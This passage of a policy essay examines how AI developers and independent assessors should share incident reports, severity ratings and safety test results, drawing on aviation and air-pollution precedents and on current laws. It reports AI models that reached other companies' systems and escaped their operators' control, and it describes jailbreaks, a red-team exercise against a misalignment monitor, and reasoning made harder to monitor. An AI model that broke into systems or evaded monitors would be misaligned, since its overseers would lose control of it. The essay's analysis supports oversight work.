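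Assessors may also have an interest in the ratings they give. A non-profit may gain from a severe rating if its donors worry about AI, or from a mild one if it hopes the developer will invite it back. The developer and assessor can limit the influence of these interests by agreeing on a rating scale before any incident happens. The scale might reserve the top rating for cases in which a model reached other people's systems and its operators could not stop it. The assessor should publish its reasons with the rating so that the developer can dispute them in public.

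The developer has to announce remedies itself, because an assessor cannot promise that another company will change its training or security. But an assessor can check whether the changes work. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour and found several new vulnerabilities. Before that exercise, OpenAI could honestly have listed the system as a safeguard without knowing about them.

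A developer can mislead readers by choosing which test scores to publish, so an assessor should run the tests on which a release depends and publish the results in time for the release. The developer can publish the other scores. Whoever ran a test should be responsible for explaining the score, since they know how they obtained it.

The developer and the third-party evaluator should each publish an overall conclusion about risk. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A single joint conclusion could easily have hidden this disagreement, which matters to anyone deciding how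 closely to watch the next model.

| Part of the disclosure | Who should publish it | When people need it | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent warning | Keep: developer | Within hours | Developer |
| Bare facts | Keep: developer, with a later check by the assessor | Within days | Developer |
| Root cause | Both | Within weeks | Each for its own explanation |
| Severity | Hand over: assessor | Within weeks | Assessor |
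| Remedies | Keep: developer, with tests by the assessor | With the facts, then as they change | Developer for the promise, assessor for the tests |
| Test scores | Hand over those that decide a release; keep the rest | By the release | Whoever ran the test |
| Overall risk conclusion | Both, separately | By the release and after a serious incident | Developer for its decision, assessor for its reasoning |

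### Who should see the details

Developers can give more detail to some audiences than to others. METR's June 2025 note, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, described the information METR thinks outsiders need in order to see these risks. Its January 2025 essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, argued that developers should be more open even about models they have not released, though they need not share everything, because openness can conflict with security.

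In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposes tiers for sharing information about tests of whether AI could help someone cause biological harm. Some information goes to the public, some goes only to networks of trusted experts, and some stays private. Under the proposal, a developer should share information more widely only if it is highly confident that doing so will not create a hazard, such as drawing attention to a dangerous idea.

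This caution is sensible for a test that might teach someone to make a pathogen. But if developers applied it to all incidents, they could keep an embarrassing failure private whenever they were unsure whether publication was safe. Developers therefore need a separate reason for withholding each detail, and someone outside the company should be able to check that reason.

A trusted intermediary, such as the auditor with privileged access that Brundage, Avin and colleagues proposed in 2020, can examine evidence that a developer cannot publish and report on it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish some of its evidence, such as information about computing power and training, so it has evaluators examine this material and share evidence and conclusions with the public.

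A third party's conclusions may reach the public without much of the evidence behind them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added that much of the removed evidence was open to several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement in interpreting that evidence, as well as its honesty.

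Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a broader problem with such arrangements. The science of how humans might lose control of AI is young, companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure the danger. An auditor who gives only a verdict may therefore replace the company's opaque judgement with another. The verdict is still useful, but other experts can find mistakes in it only if they see the evidence, so the developer should have to justify each piece of evidence it removes.

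### Results with and without safeguards

A test score can also mislead if readers do not know which version of the model produced it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that block harmful questions or answers. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI, argues that developers should publish results from both before and after they apply these safeguards.

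Suppose two models get the same score with their safeguards on because each gives useful answers to 5 of 100 dangerous questions. The first can answer 80 but refuses 75 of them, while the second never refuses but can answer only 5. If someone disables the safeguards, the first will give an attacker 80 useful answers and the second will still give 5.

Attackers can get around safeguards by using "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into complying, by retraining the model through a service the developer sells, or by stealing the model. Tests without safeguards estimate what such an attacker could gain, while tests with safeguards show how well they withstand the attacks the testers tried. Both can understate the danger, because testers may miss some of what the model can do and new jailbreaks keep appearing.

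Bowen and colleagues reviewed developers' reports, mostly on models from 2024, and found that companies rarely tested both versions, used inconsistent methods and terms, and reported many results too vaguely to guide policy. Anthropic, for example, described a "low-refusal" model without stating how often it refused. Meta summarised its tests of whether Llama 3.1 could help with chemical, biological and similar weapons in one sentence, which said it had found no meaningful increase in malicious users' abilities. OpenAI did better with o1, publishing detailed comparisons of both versions.

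In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) also tried the method on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough for the ordinary models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to make a chemical weapon and measured how often each model complied.

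OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but answered only 45% of the chemistry questions correctly. o1 would have looked as dangerous as GPT-4o if only knowledge scores had been reported, and as safe as Gemini if only compliance rates had been.

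This demonstration did not measure real danger, because answering chemistry questions is far from making a weapon and the researchers chose their cut-offs for "dangerous" arbitrarily. They also lacked access to the version without safeguards, which only the developer has. Sometimes the developer must build that version specially, because it may have trained the model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time. An assessor that must publish the decisive scores therefore needs to borrow this version or watch the developer test it. Bowen and colleagues want developers to give the full results to approved government bodies and to tell the public at least whether a model crossed a danger threshold set in advance.

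### Objections to handing over the message

Only the developer can delay a release or shut down a model, so it remains responsible for that decision whoever describes the risk. Any legal duty to report will usually remain with it as well. A developer that leaves an assessor to announce that a model is safe could still try to blame the assessor if the model causes harm. To make the developer's responsibility clear, the two can put their conclusions on record separately, exchanging them only when both are complete. However, an assessor that helped design the safeguards shares responsibility for them and is a poor judge of whether they work.

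A developer may also gain a reputation for openness by inviting outsiders in, even if it restricts what they can see. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements that OpenAI announced in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire fell short of this. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI could in many cases approve each member of the outside teams and choose which staff they spoke to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but observed that none of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

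An assessor may also soften its own report. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stood by its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims can be good practice, but readers could not judge for themselves how weak these claims were.

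OpenAI's defence is that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to an NPR report that appears on Head Topics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A better answer is to let assessors describe the restrictions they worked under, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. This answers the objection only in part, because careful readers can discount the results appropriately, but people who see only a headline about "independent assessors" probably won't. The announcement of an assessment should describe the restrictions too, since it may reach more people than the final report.

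Critics also fear that voluntary reporting will draw effort away from binding law. Legislators might feel less urgency if companies appear to be inspecting themselves, and the experts who could help write rules may be busy working inside the companies. OpenAI said its new assessments would help it meet its voluntary commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026.

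Outside reports can also create demand for regulation. A Wall Street Journal article, reprinted as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, says METR's report on Hugging Face laid the groundwork for the first great national panic over AI safety. OpenAI's agreements did not protect it from legal action. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued the company the same week, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face hack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

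This suggests that voluntary assessment and legal pressure can grow together, but a lawsuit under existing law is weak evidence about whether legislators will pass new laws. Nobody can observe what legislators would have done without the voluntary programmes. Developers and assessors can reduce the risk by publishing methods and evidence that a future regulator could use, which would also partly address Cotra's concern about opaque judgement.

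### Employees who talk to assessors

Assessors often need employees to tell them what to look for. Logs may show what a model did, but an engineer can point out that the team switched off a monitor that week or that an earlier model behaved the same way. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots. Employees will do this only if they believe they won't lose their jobs for it, and events at OpenAI in autumn 2026 gave them reason to be unsure.

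Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Both had been pressing the company to preserve "monitorability", meaning people's ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading the notes it writes while working on a problem.

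The dismissals followed an inquiry into a leak. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made its reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI's security team later asked the three to unlock their personal phones, according to the Hindustan Times reprint. The team found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denied being the source of any confidential information in the article.

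Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was his warnings about monitorability. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. He told the Journal that he had shared a proposal on monitorability with Greenblatt after removing secrets from it, and with OpenAI's permission to discuss it with him.

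Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

In their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to The Information and said they believed they had stayed within the mandates of their jobs. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies while the Hugging Face investigation was under way. They asked the company to honour its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve monitorability and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

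OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter covered. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said Wang's access to the email account was not in itself the problem.

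The two sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and that its stated concern was the handling of information. They disagree about whether the rules were clear and whether anyone broke them. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it means. A company might be vague to hide retaliation, or to protect trade secrets or employees' privacy. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, which conflicts with what Korbak says the company told him. The public evidence does not show which account is right.

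The dismissals can discourage other employees even if OpenAI was justified. Someone deciding whether to speak to an assessor knows only that METR's main contact lost his job and that he says it was for talking to METR. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Later that month, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

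### What a protected channel needs

Employees first need written rules on what they may share. Anthropic tells its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. Employees can follow that rule without asking permission for each conversation. But the exclusion can keep safety-relevant information from METR, because a model's architecture can affect how well people can monitor it, which was the subject of the dispute at OpenAI. For excluded topics, the developer could let employees tell an assessor that there is a relevant concern without describing the design.

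Employees also need a way to talk to outside evaluators without a manager present. METR proposed in October 2026 that developers allow private staff interviews, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. By contrast, OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research requires Apollo to involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without prior approval, so an employee cannot discuss a concern with Apollo without OpenAI finding out.

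Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI against rumours, but a request for confirmation could reveal who spoke, especially if few people knew the fact. Assessors should therefore try to confirm such claims from logs or documents first, and ask the employee before taking a claim to the company.

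The developer should supply an approved messaging system that keeps records, and an outside custodian should control access to conversations between employees and assessors. Investigators could then examine a suspected leak without reading every confidential concern staff had raised. The rules should distinguish an honest mistake, which an employee can report and correct, from deliberate disclosure to a competitor or journalist. An employee who deliberately discloses information in this way should not be protected merely because they also talk to an assessor.

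If a developer wants to dismiss someone who has been helping an assessor, it should give that person specific written reasons and let an independent reviewer examine the evidence before the dismissal takes effect. It could suspend the person's access to secrets during the review. The reviewer could publish a finding on whether the dismissal was connected to the assessment, leaving out trade secrets and private details. The assessor should also be free to tell the public that it lost a key contact partway through its work.

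## Choosing the outside body

A developer that wants an outsider to judge how severe an incident is, or to run the tests a release depends on, can approach several kinds of organisation. A non-profit may understand AI models very well but have no power to demand logs, while a government agency may have that power but hardly any staff who can interpret them.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests four qualities for government bodies that receive safety information: enough security to protect it, the technical competence to understand it, the authority and resources to act on it, and enough independence to act impartially. Private bodies need most of these too, and any outside body that communicates the information must also work quickly and be free to publish.

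### The candidates compared

Non-profit assessors such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, which tests models' biological capabilities, have some of the deepest expertise outside the developers, but they get access only if a developer agrees. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, says the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR has disclosed that its free use of companies' models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with company employees.

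An assessor may also restrict what its staff say. METR tells its staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information. It also asks them to leave sweeping claims, such as that no laboratory comes close to some capability, to official communications. These restrictions protect the secrets that developers share with METR, but they mean nobody should take an employee's silence about a company as reassurance.

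Commercial auditors and consultancies have more staff and long experience of checking whether companies follow written procedures, but measuring whether a model could help someone make a virus requires different skills. These firms also sell other services. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consultancy Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Accenture was already working with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest.

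Government institutes can combine technical staff with classified knowledge about weapons, and they don't need developers' fees. However, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have no legal right to test models, so they rely on agreements with developers. In June 2026, the American centre also lacked formal authorisation from Congress. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* described a draft bill that would grant this authorisation and provide up to $100 million a year for three years.

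The public may learn little even when a government sees a model early. A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary government access to new models, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised companies to consider allowing up to 30 days for this access before a release. In August, Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that officials were withholding the framework for these evaluations from the public.

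An industry association such as the Frontier Model Forum can draw on its members' experts and warn all of them quickly. To encourage developers to take part, Kolt and colleagues propose sharing contributed safety information only with developers that contribute their own. But an association is a poor choice for announcing a member's bad behavior, because its members fund it and share an interest in the industry's reputation.

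A statutory accident investigator is a permanent public body with a legal right to collect evidence after an accident. The United States has one for transport but none for AI.

| Body | Access | Expertise | Legal power | Independence | Speed | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit assessor | Developer's permission | Deep, but few people | None | Takes little or no money from developers, but needs their goodwill | Days to weeks | Whatever its contract allows |
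| Commercial auditor | Developer's permission | Strong on procedures, newer to testing models | None of its own | May sell other services to the same client | Weeks to months | Usually needs the client's consent |
| Government institute | Mostly by agreement | Deep, with classified knowledge | Little so far | No fees from developers, but open to political pressure | Days to weeks | Limited by secrecy and by officials |
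| Industry association | Through its members | Members' own experts | None | Low | Hours to days for a warning | Usually needs members' consent |
| Statutory investigator | Legal right | Own staff, with help from industry | Can compel evidence | High if its funding and appointments are secure | Weeks for first facts, often a year or more for causes | Publishes as part of its job |

Until a legislature creates an AI investigator, a non-profit is usually the best judge of a model's behaviour or an incident's severity. A government institute is better placed to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the results may be too dangerous to share widely. An audit firm can check whether a developer kept the promises in its safety policy, provided the firm sells the developer nothing else. None of these bodies can force a developer to hand over its logs.

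### How air crash investigators use company experts

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not regulate the industries involved. Some of the people who best understand a crashed aircraft work for the company that built it, and an AI investigator would likewise find that some of the best experts on a system work for its developer. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, so it needs outside help with the workload as well as the expertise.

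The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) names outside organisations as "parties" to its investigations. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, is automatically a party to aviation cases, and the NTSB chooses the others, often the manufacturer and the airline. Parties may send only people whose technical knowledge the investigators need, and nobody in a legal role. While on the case, these experts report to the NTSB. They sign a form agreeing not to withhold relevant information and acknowledging that their organisation may lose its party status for misconduct.

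Company experts then help gather the evidence. The NTSB official who leads each group of investigators writes a factual report, the parties check it for accuracy, and the agency puts it in a public file.

After that, the NTSB excludes the parties from the analysis and from writing the final report. They may submit their own view of the cause and their own safety recommendations, but these also go into the public file, where anyone can compare them with the NTSB's conclusions. The board's five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the probable cause, as the NTSB (2024) explains. They deliberate in a public meeting where the parties cannot speak to them.

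NTSB rules generally forbid parties to an investigation to release information from it before the agency does. In 2018 Tesla published its own account of a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driving system while the NTSB was still investigating, and the agency removed the company as a party. The restriction does not have to delay repairs. In its guidance, the NTSB describes quick corrective action as one purpose of the party system, since a manufacturer learns about a fault during the investigation.

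The arrangement reduces openness. Fox Rothschild's *No FOIA Disclosure* (2021) describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiff sought the NTSB's communications with parties and argued that companies with a stake in the outcome could not be neutral consultants. A federal appeals court ruled that the agency could keep the communications secret, partly because its investigator controls the parties' work and the parties promise not to use that work to prepare for litigation. The public can therefore read what a manufacturer formally proposed but may never see what its engineers told investigators during the investigation.

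An AI assessor could copy much of this by contract. The developer's engineers would help establish the facts and correct errors, and the assessor would write the analysis without them. The developer and the assessor would each publish an explanation of the cause. The developer would still send urgent warnings and publish the basic facts within days, but it would agree not to announce a cause or severity rating until the assessor had finished.

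A contract cannot give an outside body the NTSB's power to demand evidence. AI evidence is also easier to lose than wreckage, because a developer could overwrite its logs before an investigator arrives. Developers should therefore have to preserve their logs from the moment they suspect an incident.

An investigator must also know that something has happened. Plane crashes are hard to hide, but Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public learned of that summer's AI hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman has an interest in this argument because he heads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed outside verifiers. The argument is less convincing for the Hugging Face incident, since the victim noticed the activity itself, than for Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside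 companies months before Anthropic found out by searching its records.

### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a programme in 1975 to collect reports of near misses. Pilots were wary of it because the FAA could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead. The FAA pays for the system but does not see who filed a report.

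A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with their name and contact details on a detachable strip. Analysts with aviation experience read the report, look for urgent hazards and may call the person for more information. NASA then removes identifying details from the report and returns the strip as proof of submission. It alerts the FAA and others to serious hazards and adds many of the anonymous reports to a public database. This protection doesn't cover reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities.

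FAA rules prohibit the agency from using other reports to punish the people who filed them. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it normally waives the penalty if the violation was unintentional, the person reported it to NASA within ten days, and the person had committed no other violation in the previous five years.

Suppose a pilot has strayed from the assigned altitude, the penalty is $10,000, and there is a 5% chance that the FAA will find out. Keeping quiet has an expected cost of $500. Reporting the mistake to a regulator that punishes every violation would cost $10,000. Reporting it to NASA costs almost nothing, because the FAA cannot use the report and will probably waive the penalty if it learns of the mistake elsewhere. The pilot is better off reporting to NASA than keeping quiet.

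Staff at AI companies could use a similar system to report near misses, such as accidentally switching off a monitor. The host should understand AI but have no power to punish the companies or their staff. The UK AI Security Institute fits this description better than a regulator would. The American centre belongs to the Department of Commerce, and a bill now before Congress would give the department the power to suspend models. Employees and companies might then come to distrust the centre, as pilots distrusted the FAA.

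Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Many thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a few people at one company may have worked on a particular training run, so a manager might recognize who filed a report even with the name removed. The host could wait until it had several similar reports and then publish the hazard they share. If the danger was urgent, it could privately warn other developers sooner.

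Such a system also cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows what share of the people who encounter it report it. It would be useful for discovering hazards, but a serious incident would still need a compulsory report and an investigation.

### An air-pollution referee funded by both sides

The Health Effects Institute, a non-profit, has studied air pollution since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have typically each provided about half of its core funding. The agency may have to defend strict rules and the carmakers have to pay for them, so a bias in either direction would offend one of the main funders. One committee chooses and oversees the research, a separate committee reviews the results, and the institute publishes its studies whether or not they find harm.

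Its best-known test involved the Harvard Six Cities study, which followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, the researchers reported in 1993 that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this result when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the underlying data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality.

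Harvard asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. An expert panel chose a team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, who had not taken part in the original study, and Harvard gave the team the confidential data. The team first checked samples of the data against the original records and repeated the main calculations. It then tested whether the result held under different statistical methods and after accounting for other possible explanations, such as differences in income between cities.

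In 2000 the team reported that it had found only minor errors and had largely reproduced the original result. It also found that the link between pollution and death was stronger among people with less education, which was a new result. A separate panel reviewed the work, and the institute published the panel's comments with the report.

This process let outsiders examine evidence the public could not see and do more than give a verdict on it. An AI assessor could do the same with a developer's secret test data by rerunning the analysis, trying other assumptions and publishing how much the conclusion changed. This would partly answer Cotra's objection to auditors who give only a verdict.

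Joint funding is harder to copy. It works for air pollution because the two funders have different interests and neither can easily control the institute alone. A fund that only AI developers paid into would lack this balance, because developers share an interest in avoiding strict rules. Money from governments, insurers or companies that buy AI could help provide it.

The reanalysis took about three years, far too long for a decision about releasing a model. It also did not end the political dispute, and members of Congress were still demanding the data in 2013. A respected reviewer can settle whether a calculation was wrong without persuading people who object to the rules that follow from the result.

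### What current rules require

The rules mostly require developers to report to governments, and few guarantee that the public will hear from an outside assessor. The table shows them as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Outside assessor | Incident reports | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not compulsory; developers must disclose how far they used one | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | Safety frameworks, model reports and a yearly anonymous summary of incidents |
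| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 | Not compulsory | To a new state office within 72 hours | Safety frameworks and the office's annual report |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Expected under the voluntary code, with exceptions | To the EU's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the code | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk |
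| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House; sponsors are rewriting it | Yearly audits for large developers; licensed verifiers for the largest | To the Department of Commerce within 72 hours | Redacted audits and assessments, and a yearly anonymous summary of incidents |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; signed September 2026 | External auditor by 31 December 2026 | No common procedure | No promise to publish audits |

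The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not count, unless it had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state also exempts incident reports from its public records law, so the public would normally see only the yearly summary.

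The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it does not require outside testing. Developers that sign the code of practice promise to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they cannot find anyone qualified after a genuine search. The second exception will matter as long as qualified evaluators are scarce. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out in July 2025.

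### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes furthest towards giving outsiders a legal role. Its broader definition of an incident covers any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is injured. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred, and tell law enforcement within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

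The bill would require a yearly audit of any frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own safety framework. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed "independent verification organisation", which would judge whether the framework was good enough. A company that follows a weak framework might therefore pass the audit but fail the verifier's assessment.

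A verifier would report at least every six months and send the full report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften a finished report before officials saw it. The verifier would also have to describe any limits on its access. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

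The public would receive less information. The developer would publish the report within 30 days but could remove trade secrets and information that might endanger security, provided it described and justified each kind of removal. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge an excessive redaction, but the bill gives the public no similar way to do so. The bill would also exempt the verifiers' reports from federal freedom of information requests.

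Under the licensing rules, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected, but not if it had already identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give it a reason to warn even in doubtful cases, which might offset the temptation to please its client. But the verifier would also raise more false alarms, so its warnings would be somewhat weaker evidence.

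The bill's prospects are uncertain. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), its main sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible vote in December. The bill as introduced would have blocked state laws on the same subjects, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office named those of California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan, the lead Democratic sponsor, released an outline that would let more protective state laws stand. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the new text was not yet public.

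If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), which may help Trahan's version. Meanwhile, states are continuing to legislate. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia plans to revive a bill requiring safety protocols, incident reports and protection for employees who disclose problems (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

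### The Accord's deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has already led to appointments, although it has no legal force. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. President Trump called the agreement morally binding and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

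On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January deadline.

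These dates put the auditor's appointment a month before the deadline for the standards it may have to check. The Accord does not name a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so companies can choose different kinds of auditor and different methods. One company could hire a non-profit to attack its monitoring system while another hired an accountant to confirm that its own system existed, and both would have met the deadline.

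The Accord, as worded in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), directs the auditors' reports to the board committee. None of its four layers requires publication. The Accord could therefore help directors discover problems that managers hid from them, but the public will learn of those problems only if the company or its contract with the auditor allows it.

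### Too few assessors and too little notice

All of these arrangements need qualified assessors. Freedman told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. A strict ban on past connections could therefore exclude many of the most capable assessors, so it may be better to bar them only from work involving their former employers or close friends.

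New funding is easing the shortage for at least one assessor. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Its team at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident still had only three people (METR, 2026).

Short notice can harm a test even when an assessor has enough staff. SecureBio reported that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model before release, but that it received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several assessors have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the time it had. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

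Suppose six developers each release six models a year, and a team needs 20 business days to test each model for a particular danger. That makes 720 days of work, which three teams could complete in a year if the releases were evenly spaced. But if all six developers released a model in the same month, six teams would have to work at once. Developers could reduce the number of assessors they need by booking tests earlier. An assessor should publish how much time it asked for and how much it received, as SecureBio did, so that readers can judge whether a clean result came from a rushed test.

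### The assessor as a security risk

An assessor that works with several developers may hold secrets from all of them, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. METR described two security incidents it had in 2026 and concluded that the attackers probably did not obtain sensitive information in either.

In March attackers stole a digital key that let them use publicly available AI models on METR's account. A researcher had left the key on a personal server, and a flaw in an app there had silently switched off the login check. Over three weeks the attackers used credits worth about $600,000. METR did not notice at first because its own large tests often cause heavy use and strange errors. The model's developer had donated the credits, so METR received no bill that would have alerted it to the theft, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key.

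In May, other attackers, who seemed to want money and perhaps access to frontier models, used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a route into a database containing some sensitive material from models. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they discovered how to exploit it.

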